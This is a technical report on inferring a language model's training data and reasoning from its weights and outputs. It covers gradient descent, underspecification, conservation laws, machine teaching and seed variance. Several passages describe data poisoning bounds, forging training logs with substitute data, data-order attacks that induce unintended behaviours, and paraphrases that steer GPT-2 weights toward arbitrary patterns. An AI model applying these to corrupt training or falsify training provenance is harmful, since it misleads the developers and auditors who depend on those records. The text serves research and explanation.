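# What a Language Model's Weights and Outputs Reveal About Its Training Data and Its Reasoning

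## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights step by step on a large body of text, the training data. Someone examining a finished model can see its outputs, sometimes its weights, and almost never its training data. They may still want to use the model's behavior to infer what it learned from or how it arrives at its answers. Whether they can depends largely on exactly what they ask.

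### One puzzle, two explanations

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. Oliver must be a knight, because if he were a knave, Jacob's claim would amount to "I am a knave", which neither a knight nor a knave can say. Oliver's claim is therefore true, so Jacob is a knave.

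Suppose a model gives this answer. One person says that its training data must have included such puzzles, and another says that the model must have reasoned.

Both can cite evidence. If "knave" becomes "knight" in Oliver's claim, the puzzle is as easy as before, but both men are now knights, so a stored answer to the original is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often giving the stock solution to the original puzzle. Most of those models are now at least a generation old, but the pattern persists. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models did worse when a question had the form of a riddle but needed a literal answer, though one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to literal reasoning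 in the large majority of cases. The paper tentatively attributes the worse performance to retrieval from memory.

The other person can point to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 10,000 puzzles with eight inhabitants, using only the questions and final answers. Its accuracy on other eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52 per cent. Random guessing would get all eight identities right about once in 256 attempts. There are about 10²⁴ distinct puzzles of that size, so memorising 10,000 answers would be of little direct help with new ones. The model may still have learned shortcuts that work on only some of the puzzles, a possibility that Xie and colleagues leave open, and their fine-tuned models also memorised heavily.

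Both people can be right, because one is making a claim about the training data and the other about what happens inside the model. A model might learn from thousands of such puzzles how to work out new ones.

In this report, an *ability* is reliable success on a class of tasks, however the model achieves it. *Recall* is producing an answer by retrieving it, or a close variant of it, from what the model stored during training. A model's *computation* is the sequence of internal steps by which its weights turn an input into an output, so recall is one kind of computation. *Reasoning* is working out an answer through intermediate results that the answer depends on.

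Outputs can clearly rule something out and still leave open which of these took place. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three frontier models on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. The models also attempted versions with some of the material removed, and some of their answers could not have been derived from what remained. The models may have remembered the published solution, carried over expectations from languages with far more text, or done both. The paper does not try to separate these possibilities.

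### From text to weights

A model's *architecture* is the fixed arrangement of multiplications, additions and other operations that the model applies to an input. The weights are the adjustable numbers that these operations use. Together, the architecture and weights determine the output probabilities for every input. Training begins from an *initialisation*, a set of weights that is usually random and produces worthless predictions.

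The right answer at each point in a text is the word that comes next. In the sentence "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", the correct continuation after "Jacob is a" is "knave", treated here as a single token. If the model assigns that word probability p, the *loss* at this point is −ln p, which is about 1.39 if p is 0.25, about 0.69 if p is 0.5, and zero if p is 1. Training lowers the average loss, an objective that does not specifically concern logic. When a puzzle is followed by its solution in the text, the model can predict the solution well by working it out or by having memorised it.

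The computer does not process all the text at once. It takes a *batch*, a small selection of examples, and computes for each weight how steeply the average loss on that batch would rise if the weight rose slightly. These slopes together are the *gradient*. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a paper about making models forget particular data, write the step like this:

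$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M_{w_t}(x_i),\,y_i)}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all weights after $t$ steps, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $x_i$ is one example, and $y_i$ is the right output for it (for a language model, the next token). $M_{w_t}(x_i)$ is the model's current output for $x_i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the step. If the slope for one weight averages 4 over the batch and the learning rate is 0.001, that weight falls by 0.004. The update depends only on the average slope, so two examples with slopes 3 and 5 move the weight as far as two examples with slopes 1 and 7. This makes *forging* possible, which means replacing the data in a training log (the record of successive weights and batches) with other data that give almost the same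 updates.

Many repetitions of this step produce the finished weights. One can write the whole process as a function:

$$w = T(A,\, w_0,\, D,\, \pi,\, P)$$

$A$ is the architecture, $w_0$ the initialisation, $D$ the dataset, $\pi$ the order in which the data arrive, and $P$ the procedure: the update rule, the learning rate, the number of steps and whatever else the developer specifies. If all five stay the same, training should produce the same weights every time, apart from small rounding differences across hardware. Changing any of them will generally change the weights. In an attack by Shumailov and colleagues, which Thudi and colleagues build on, an adversary who controls only the order of the data can slow learning, stop it, or induce behaviours not present in the dataset.

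For current chat assistants, $P$ has several stages, and the later ones typically train on text that the model has written and that people or programs have scored. So $D$ typically includes text written during training as well as documents that existed beforehand.

### Four questions about the same weights

Given a finished set of weights, one can ask at least four things, and discussions often slide from one to another.

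Weights are *reachable* if some allowed dataset would produce them under a specified training procedure and initialisation. If the procedure takes only ten steps and caps the size of each, for example, no text can move the weights far from where they started, so distant weights are unreachable.

Thudi and colleagues define precisely when a dataset could have produced a model's weights. Given fixed starting weights and a fixed update rule, there must be a log of batches from the dataset and intermediate weights that leads from the starting weights to the final ones. Recomputing each step must reproduce the recorded result to within a small tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding differences between hardware, and they treat its proper size as an open research question. They don't restrict the order of the data, which makes the condition easier to meet than it would be under ordinary random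 shuffling.

*Did this dataset produce the weights?* A log that passes the check does not settle this historical question. The check shows that the recorded training could have produced the weights, but another log with other data may pass too. That a dataset could have produced the weights is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to conclude that it did. Thudi and colleagues argue that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, and they infer that exhibiting the weights cannot prove that a given document played no part in training.

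*What computation do the weights perform?* Here the weights and the architecture are enough, at least in principle. An investigator could trace the internal steps from input to output while knowing nothing about the training data. (Some philosophers would add that history still matters to whether those steps deserve the name of reasoning.)

Taken literally, the claim that such puzzles "must have been" in the training data means that no dataset without them could have produced a model that solves them. One counterexample is enough to refute that, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the training data *probably* contained such puzzles.

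### The argument

A sceptic about all inference from a model's behaviour to its origins or its inner workings could argue as follows.

1. Training data do not fix the weights. The same text, with another initialisation or another order, gives other weights.
2. Weights do not fix the training data. Different datasets can give the same weights, or almost the same.
3. So an ability reveals little about the examples behind it.
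4. So outputs reveal little about the internal computation.

Step 1 is nearly trivial in its weakest form, since renumbering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defends a stronger form, that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently to new inputs. This is usually called *underspecification*, the condition in which training data and test scores leave several different models equally acceptable. The paper still holds that patterns in the data shape the structure inside the model, through intermediate links that researchers do not yet understand well.

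Step 3 moves from "do not fix" to "reveals little", which is a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total does not determine what they bought, which could be one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. But it does rule out six oranges and guarantee an even number of apples. The entry also reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that writers on science draw radical conclusions about the limits of evidence by equivocating between weak forms of underdetermination, which are easy to establish, and much stronger forms, which are not. Step 3 is open to the same complaint unless somebody shows how *much* the training data can vary while the ability stays the same.

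Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps. They concern how training data determines weights, while step 4 concerns how weights determine outputs. This second relation is not loose in the same way, because the weights fix the output probabilities. The sceptic needs further premises. One is that different computations produce the same outputs, both on familiar inputs and on any new ones a tester might devise. Another is that ordinary training produces these computations with roughly comparable probability, since a computation that training almost never produces gives little reason for doubt.

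The networks that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe generalise differently, so their outputs would differ on some input outside the training data. They therefore do not support the premise about agreement. They support the narrower claim that success on familiar inputs is weak evidence about the computation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use them to make a similar point, that standard testing cannot give assurances of safety for a widely deployed system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a choice that the evidence at hand leaves open from one that all possible evidence would leave open. Much of what makes step 4 attractive seems to be evidence for the first kind.

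### Possible histories and probable ones

The tool for keeping "possible" and "probable" apart is the *likelihood ratio*. Take two incompatible hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and some evidence $E$. The ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

that is, how probable the evidence is if $H_1$ holds, divided by how probable it is if $H_2$ holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the evidence supports $H_1$ over $H_2$ exactly when the probability on top is the greater, and the ratio measures how strong the support is. At a ratio of 1 the evidence is useless for choosing between the two. The ratio does not by itself tell anyone how probable $H_1$ is. For that, one multiplies it by the odds that $H_1$ had against $H_2$ before the evidence came in.

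An example with invented numbers illustrates how this bears on step 3. Let $H_1$ be that the training data contained many knights-and-knaves puzzles, $H_2$ that it contained none, and $E$ that the model passes a test by solving nine in ten fresh puzzles. If a model trained without any such puzzles passes, then $P(E \mid H_2)$ is above zero, but one run is not enough to determine how far above. Suppose an experimenter trains a hundred models on each kind of text, and 60 pass with the puzzles while 3 pass without them. The estimated ratio is 20, so a pass is still decent evidence that puzzles were in the data. If 55 had passed without them, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the sceptic would be right about this ability.

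Alternative training histories should be compared by how probable each makes the model's weights. The absolute probabilities don't matter, because any exact list of billions of weights is extremely improbable on every dataset, including the one that produced it. The odds of each history before examining the model also matter. For example, knights-and-knaves puzzles have been in print at least since a 1978 book by the logician Raymond Smullyan, so a model trained on a large part of the web very probably had some in its training data, whatever its outputs look like.

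The same arithmetic applies to the computation, where the two hypotheses are that the model works the puzzle out and that it recalls a stored answer to the original. On the original puzzle about Oliver and Jacob, the model might give the right answer with probability 0.95 under either hypothesis, so a correct answer has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. On the version with one word changed, the model might be right with probability 0.9 if it works the puzzle out and 0.05 if it recalls the old answer, for a ratio of 18. These figures are invented too, and the 0.05 assumes that the changed version was not in the training data. Xie and colleagues printed that version, with its answer, in their 2024 paper. If a model's training data include the paper, the model could recall the new answer as well, and the ratio would fall back towards 1.

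## The mathematics of which weights a dataset can produce

A model with a single weight is enough to prove the sceptic's second step, that weights do not fix the training data. Let the model predict $y = wx$, and let the loss be the squared error, which is the square of the gap between the prediction and the right answer, added up over the examples. Setting the slope of this loss to zero gives the best weight for any dataset of pairs $(x, y)$:

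$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The datasets {(1, 2)}, {(1, 1), (1, 3)} and {(1, 0), (2, 5)} all give $w = 2$. For the second and third, the formula comes to 4/2 and 10/5. Only {(1, 2)} contains an example that obeys the rule $y = 2x$. Someone with only the final weight could not tell whether the training data contained any examples that obey the rule the model now follows.

The formula depends on the data only through two sums, so any dataset whose sum in the numerator is twice the sum in the denominator produces the required weight. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gives a similar case for a program that fits a bell curve to a list of numbers. The curve depends only on how many numbers there are, their sum and the sum of their squares. The lists 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, 2.15, 0.35 (the second rounded to two decimal places) match on all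 three, so both produce the same curve.

Exact agreement is harder to get when the labels can only be yes or no. *Logistic regression* is a model that gives a positive label the probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and its loss is the $-\ln p$ of the previous section. Suppose every input is 1. The best $w$ makes this probability equal to the share of positive labels, so it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of positives to negatives. With 22 positives out of 25, $w = \ln(22/3)$, or about 1.99. To get exactly 2, the ratio would have to be $e^2$, which is irrational, so no pair of whole numbers has that ratio. A dataset with 133 positives out of 151 gives about 1.99998. Finite datasets can therefore produce some weights exactly and can only approximate others, though as closely as one likes. The difference hardly matters for a real network, because computers round every weight. If all 25 labels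 are positive, the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so no weight is best, and the final value depends on when training stops.

So far, we have said that a dataset "gives" a weight if no other weight has a lower loss. A separate requirement is that training reaches that weight from its starting point.

### Weights that training cannot reach

Take a model that multiplies two weights together, $f(x) = abx$. The settings (√2, √2) and (4, 0.5) both compute $y = 2x$. Start from $a = b = 1$ and train by *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent whose steps are infinitely small. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, the chain rule gives

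$$\frac{da}{dt} = -gb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -ga$$

The data affect this motion only through the number $g$. On any dataset, the weights can move only forwards or backwards along the direction $(b, a)$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2a(-gb) - 2b(-ga) = 0$$

so $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. It is 0 at the start and 15.75 at (4, 0.5), so no dataset leads from one to the other. Training on {(1, 2)} takes the weights towards (√2, √2) instead.

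This restriction can also rule out functions, although not in the case above, where (√2, √2) computes the same function. From $a = b = 1$ the weights stay equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. No dataset can then produce $y = -3x$. If the training data are {(1, −3)}, both weights shrink towards zero and stall there. From $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, the same data do lead to $y = -3x$. A model can therefore fail to learn a function because of where training started, even when the data contain good examples of it.

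Researchers call a quantity like $a^2 - b^2$ a *conservation law*. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) distinguishes quantities that stay constant during training on one particular dataset from those that stay constant on any dataset. A proof that training cannot reach certain weights needs the second kind, because it rules out a target without a search through datasets. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) remarks, however, that requiring constancy on every dataset may appear overly restrictive. To find such laws, one collects all the directions in which data could push the weights from a given point, a set that *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) calls the gradient flow distribution, and looks for quantities that do not change along any of them.

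Larger networks have laws of the same type. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives them for the attention layer, the part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another. An attention layer has four tables of weights, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ (query, key, value and output), and under gradient flow no data can change $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ or $VV^\top - OO^\top$. If each table has 128 rows and 4,096 columns, these two expressions contain 16,512 independent numbers, while the layer has about 2.1 million weights. Training keeps all 16,512 numbers at their starting values, so almost every setting of the layer is unreachable from a given start. The weights can still move over a surface with more than 99 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space. In layers with several attention units side by side, each unit obeys the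 same laws, but whether such layers also obey others is an open question.

*Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) proves that a nonlinear architecture can divide the space of weights into regions that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data or the loss. It also proves that linear models, including the single-weight model $y = wx$, have no such barriers. In one of the paper's nonlinear examples, if a network's two internal units start out identical, they stay identical, so the network never computes anything that a single unit could not. Random starting weights avoid this problem.

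Actual training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate $\eta$, one step turns $a$ into $a - \eta g b$ and $b$ into $b - \eta g a$, which multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$. A difference of zero stays zero, so training from $a = b = 1$ still cannot reach (4, 0.5) or $y = -3x$. From $a = 2$, $b = 1$, however, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ and $g = 2$ leads to (1.8, 0.6), and the difference falls from 3 to 2.88. The data can therefore change the difference, but only slowly if the steps are small. Marcotte and colleagues show that the average drift is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, so taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, cuts this limit to a tenth. Their proof assumes that the gradients stay bounded, which they say is not generally assured in deep networks. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) found that the corresponding quantities in a small classifier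 of handwritten digits stayed almost perfectly constant until the steps were so large that training was nearly unstable. They drifted more with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does little to expand the set of weights a dataset can produce. Under gradient flow, it makes $a^2 - b^2$ shrink on a schedule that no dataset can affect.

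The choice of update rule matters more. Language-model developers mostly use Adam or a close relative, which sets the size of each weight's step separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses only the sign of each slope. For $f(x) = abx$, it keeps $|a| - |b|$ constant, so training that starts at (1, 1) again cannot reach (4, 0.5). But for larger two-layer linear networks and for attention layers, their numerical search found no quantity that stays constant. The two-weight example therefore proves that unreachable weights can exist, but it is little help in identifying which weights a real language model could not have reached, apart from those too far from its starting point to reach with the number and size of steps it took.

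### Searching for a dataset

One can also start from the weights and look for data that would produce them. *Machine teaching* is the name for this search. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, set it out as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\min_{D}\ \lVert \hat\theta(D) - \theta^* \rVert^2 + c\,|D| \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(x, y, \theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2 \Big]$$

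The right-hand part is ordinary training: given a dataset $D$, it returns the weights $\hat\theta(D)$ that minimize the loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The left-hand part varies the dataset, compares the resulting weights with the target $\theta^*$, and adds a penalty $c$ for each example to favor small datasets.

A well-chosen dataset can be far smaller than a random one that produces the same accuracy. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, above which every item is positive. With randomly drawn examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs to provide only two, one just below it and one just above. Someone who assumed the examples were random and estimated their number from the program's accuracy would overestimate it by a factor of about 500.

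Zhu and colleagues compare the dataset to a coded message and the learning algorithm to the decoder. Many datasets can produce the same model, and which ones do depends on the algorithm. For $y = wx$ without a penalty, {(1, 2)} gives $w = 2$. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ adds 1 to the denominator of the formula, so the same dataset gives $2/(1+1) = 1$. To get $w = 2$ from one example with input 1, the teacher now has to supply the label 4, even though the rule being taught gives 2. A teacher who knows that there is a penalty but not how strong it is can rely on no finite dataset to teach the target exactly. Anyone who tries to infer the data from finished weights without knowing the training procedure has a similar problem, since a dataset that fits the weights under one procedure may not fit them under another.

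For a language model, the inner level is a whole training run, so searching by trying one dataset after another is impractical. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to approximate the search. One model writes paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continues its training on them. For each paraphrase, the researchers calculate how much closer GPT-2 would come to the target if that text counted slightly more in training. They use the result to reward the model that writes the paraphrases, and it gradually learns to produce texts that move GPT-2's weights toward the target.

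The targets were deliberately odd. In one experiment, the pattern of which weights rose and which fell during training was meant to draw the number 67 in a 6 by 7 patch of GPT-2's output layer. After 96 training steps on the paraphrases, all 42 weights had moved in the intended direction. If each direction had been a coin flip, this would happen about once in 4.4 trillion attempts. The perfect result took a second run of the search, and it came only when the reward calculation covered all 96 steps. In another experiment, a 21 by 21 patch formed a QR code. Encyclopaedia paraphrases can evidently carry arbitrary patterns into a model's weights that are unrelated to what the articles are about. However, the experiments targeted only the direction of change in 42 or 441 of GPT-2's more than one hundred million weights, and nothing in them suggests that the method could control all of the weights.

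*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) applies the same kind of search to released models. It assumes access to the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and looks for data that would work as well for fine-tuning as the developer's data. This is a sensible goal when many datasets lead to similar weights, but finding such data would not show that the developer used it.

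### When no training data will do

A search may also fail because there is nothing to find. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a condition for this. Their subject is data poisoning, the corruption of a model through added training examples, but the central result is a general piece of geometry. Part of the training data is fixed, and someone may choose the rest freely. Call the fixed data $\mu$, the free data $\nu$ and the share of free data $q$. For target weights $w$, let $\mathbf{g}(\mu; w)$ be the average gradient of the loss over the fixed data, and define $\mathbf{g}(\nu; w)$ likewise. Lu and colleagues define $w$ as reachable if some allowed choice of $\nu$ makes the two parts cancel:

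$$(1-q)\,\mathbf{g}(\mu; w) + q\,\mathbf{g}(\nu; w) = 0$$

Each example can be thought of as a push on the weights, and training that has arrived at $w$ will stay there if the pushes balance. Let $G$ be the set of average gradients that allowed data can have at $w$. The main theorem is that $w$ is reachable exactly when zero is among the mixtures $(1-q)\,\mathbf{g}(\mu; w) + q\,\mathbf{g}$, with $\mathbf{g}$ taken from $G$. This set of mixtures grows with $q$, and when all the data are free ($q = 1$) it is $G$ itself. If every possible training distribution is allowed and $G$ still does not contain zero, no training distribution yields $w$.

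In logistic regression with every input equal to 1 and a penalty of $0.05w^2$ added to the loss, no dataset yields $w = 2$. At that weight, the penalty has a slope of 0.2, and the rest of the loss has a slope of 0.88 minus the share of positive labels. Even if every label is positive, the total slope is about 0.08, so every possible dataset pushes the weight downwards. The largest weight that any dataset of this kind yields is about 1.63. With squared error and labels that can be any number, a large enough label can cancel any push. Lu and colleagues find that every target is then reachable, with or without a penalty, even if only an arbitrarily small share of the data can be chosen freely.

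The theorem can also say how much free data a target requires. For logistic regression without a penalty, and with inputs of any size, the product of $w$ and the average gradient of the free data can never fall below about −0.28. So the number of free examples per fixed example must be at least

$$\tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle w,\, \mathbf{g}(\mu; w) \rangle}{0.28},\ 0 \right\}$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose that there are 100 fixed examples, all with input 1 and half of them positive, and that the target is again $w = 2$. The top of the fraction is $2 \times 0.38$, or 0.76, and with unrounded figures the minimum comes to 274 free examples. If the free examples must also have input 1, it takes 320 to bring the weight up to 2. Below the minimum, no choice of added data will do, however ingenious.

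For networks that choose among several classes, a similar bound is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not guarantee that suitable data exist. The bound becomes less demanding as the number of classes rises. With ten classes, for example, the 0.28 becomes about 1.10. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this necessary condition in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* to estimate, from a trained image classifier, the smallest amount of data that could have changed a given prediction.

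In this report, weights are "reachable" only if a stated procedure gets to them from a stated start. Lu and colleagues define the term differently. For example, the model $f(x) = abx$ fits the dataset {(1, 2)} perfectly at $(a, b) = (4, 0.5)$. The gradient there is zero, so their definition counts these weights as reachable, although gradient flow from (1, 1) never arrives at them. Their definition also excludes some weights that training does produce. If a developer stops training while the loss is still falling, the gradient on the training data is not zero at the final weights, even though training on those data produced them.

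For language models the definition turns out to exclude very little. Suppose that a model generates its own training text, choosing each next token $y$ with the probability $p_y$ that it assigns to that token. The average gradient of the loss at that point is

$$-\sum_y p_y\, \nabla \ln p_y \;=\; -\sum_y \nabla p_y \;=\; -\nabla \sum_y p_y \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If any text is allowed and the loss has no penalty on large weights, then every setting of the weights has a training distribution on which it would stay put, namely the model's own output. For an untrained network that output is gibberish. (A finite sample matches the probabilities only approximately, just as 22 positives out of 25 only approximate $w = 2$.) A proof that some language model's weights could not have come from any text will therefore have to use something else, such as the starting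 point, the number of steps, the penalty or a restriction on what text is allowed.

### Counting datasets and weights

Counting shows, without any theory of training, that different datasets must sometimes produce the same weights. Llama 3 is one of the models that *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* lists as having open weights but not open data. In round numbers, its 8-billion-weight version trained on 15 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the whole training sequence takes about 255 trillion bits. At 16 bits each, the weights take 128 billion bits. There are therefore about $2^{255\ \text{trillion}}$ possible training sequences of that length, but at most $2^{128\ \text{billion}}$ possible settings of the weights.

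If the architecture, initialisation and training procedure are fixed, each training sequence leads to one setting of the weights. (Letting them vary, as they do between real runs, only adds more possible histories.) There are far fewer settings than sequences, with an average of about $2^{254.9\ \text{trillion}}$ sequences per setting. The sequences that share their weights with no other cannot outnumber the settings, so they are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. Nearly every possible training sequence therefore produces exactly the same weights as at least one other.

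An average of $2^{254.9\ \text{trillion}}$ sequences per setting does not guarantee that every setting, or even most settings, has a sequence that leads to it. With a learning rate of zero, all $2^{255\ \text{trillion}}$ sequences would lead to the initial weights, and the average would be the same.

The count also doesn't show that the rival datasets are readable text. Nearly all sequences of 15 trillion tokens are gibberish, and the count treats them the same as real documents. A more careful count partly fixes this. If a real dataset of that size has, once in every hundred tokens, a word that could be swapped for an equally natural one, such as "large" for "big", then there are 150 billion independent choices and $2^{150\ \text{billion}}$ readable versions of the dataset. This is still more than the $2^{128\ \text{billion}}$ possible settings of the weights, so by the same reasoning as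 before, nearly all the readable versions must share their weights with another readable version.

These versions differ only in their choice of synonyms, so if one contains knights-and-knaves puzzles, they all do. The sceptic needs two datasets that give the same weights, one with the puzzles and one without. Counting can't prove that such a pair exists. Sequences without any such puzzle vastly outnumber the weight settings, and so do sequences with plenty of them, but the two groups might still lead to entirely separate sets of weights. To prove that a pair exists, somebody has to construct the substitute data. Forging is an attempt to do this one training step at a time.

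## Repeated training on the same data

A single number, the *seed*, determines the random choices in training, usually the initial weights and the order of the examples. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers train on the same data with several seeds and compare the results. Two runs may produce networks that behave differently, networks that behave alike but compute their outputs differently, or networks that are identical except for the order of their parts.

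### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for underspecification in models built for practical use. They trained each model several times and compared the results on unfamiliar inputs and on held-out data, which are examples set aside for testing from the same source as the training data.

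Underspecification resembles a better-known problem. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in its training pictures, so relying on them would raise the score of any network trained on those pictures. In an underspecified case, a network can score just as well without the flaw, and chance determines which networks develop it.

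D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test score gave little hint of which networks would do better. Two of the networks typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary test photographs and on 51 per cent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a harder collection. (Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26 per cent, so some of this disagreement is just two networks being wrong in different ways.)

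Their language experiments used BERT, a model with 340 million weights. They trained it from scratch five times and then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, the 100 models did almost equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and as high as 0.7 in others. Models that did better on the similarity task were only slightly more likely to have a strong correlation with the share of women.

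Two people who each examined one model, one with a correlation of 0.7 and the other with 0.3, would infer different levels of stereotyping in the training text, even though both models learned from the same text. All 100 correlations were positive, so a correlation of −0.5 would have been good evidence of different data or a different training procedure. Repeated runs provide the frequencies used to estimate a likelihood ratio. Here they show that the direction of the stereotype is much better evidence about the data than its exact strength, which is weak evidence.

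The random seeds of both the original training and the fine-tuning mattered. On the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same original run tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning had not erased the random differences between the original runs.

### Fifty runs of small language models

The models in the BERT study are encoders, which are built to analyse a text rather than continue it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 training runs of models that continue text, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run took 143,000 steps and used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens long. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into batches, so comparing the runs does not separate the effect of the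 initial weights from the effect of the data order.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent from seed to seed. The individual answers were much less so. The researchers measured agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same option, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so at a kappa of 0.5 the models choose the same option on 62.5 per cent of the questions. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore get rather different questions right.

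It is unclear how much this disagreement means. The models are weak, and on several of the harder tests they did no better than guessing. When a model scores two options almost equally, a tiny difference in weights can change which one it picks, even if nothing important about how it works has changed. Van der Wal and colleagues found evidence that the models are similar internally. They trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from each model's internal state, and the results were close across seeds. The models also learned this information at about the same point in training.

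Two of the ten runs of the largest model went wrong, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. Statistics of their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their test scores did. None of the 40 runs of smaller models failed like this. The largest model in the collection has about a twentieth as many weights as the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, so the results are at best a rough guide to how much chance matters at the size of current systems. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one larger experiment, in which Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model ten times, but the intermediate weights from those runs are not public.

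### Different weights, same function

The most obvious way to compare two runs is to subtract one list of weights from the other. This doesn't work, because a network's internal units have no natural order. Take a network with two of them,

$$f(x) = v_1\, r(u_1 x) + v_2\, r(u_2 x)$$

where $r(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. (This function, called ReLU, is very common in neural networks.) The settings $u_1 = 2, v_1 = 3, u_2 = -1, v_2 = 4$ and $u_1 = -1, v_1 = 4, u_2 = 2, v_2 = 3$ differ in every weight, but they give the same output for every $x$, since the two terms have merely changed places. A layer with 128 units has 128! such orderings, or about $4 \times 10^{215}$.

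These reordered copies are also equally probable. Training usually draws the initial weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so swapping units 1 and 2 gives an equally likely starting point. The update rule treats the units alike, so training from the swapped start on the same batches produces the same final network with those two units swapped. Which copy a run produces therefore gives no information about the training data.

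With ReLU units, doubling $u_1$ and halving $v_1$ also leaves the output unchanged. These copies are not all equally probable, and training from a given start may be unable to reach some of them, as with the weights (4, 0.5) earlier.

A fair comparison of runs has to use something that does not depend on this relabelling, such as the outputs. But two runs that give the same outputs on a test can still differ on other inputs, and nobody can try every input to a language model. Researchers have therefore put a lot of work into a task small enough to check completely.

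### Two ways to add on a clock

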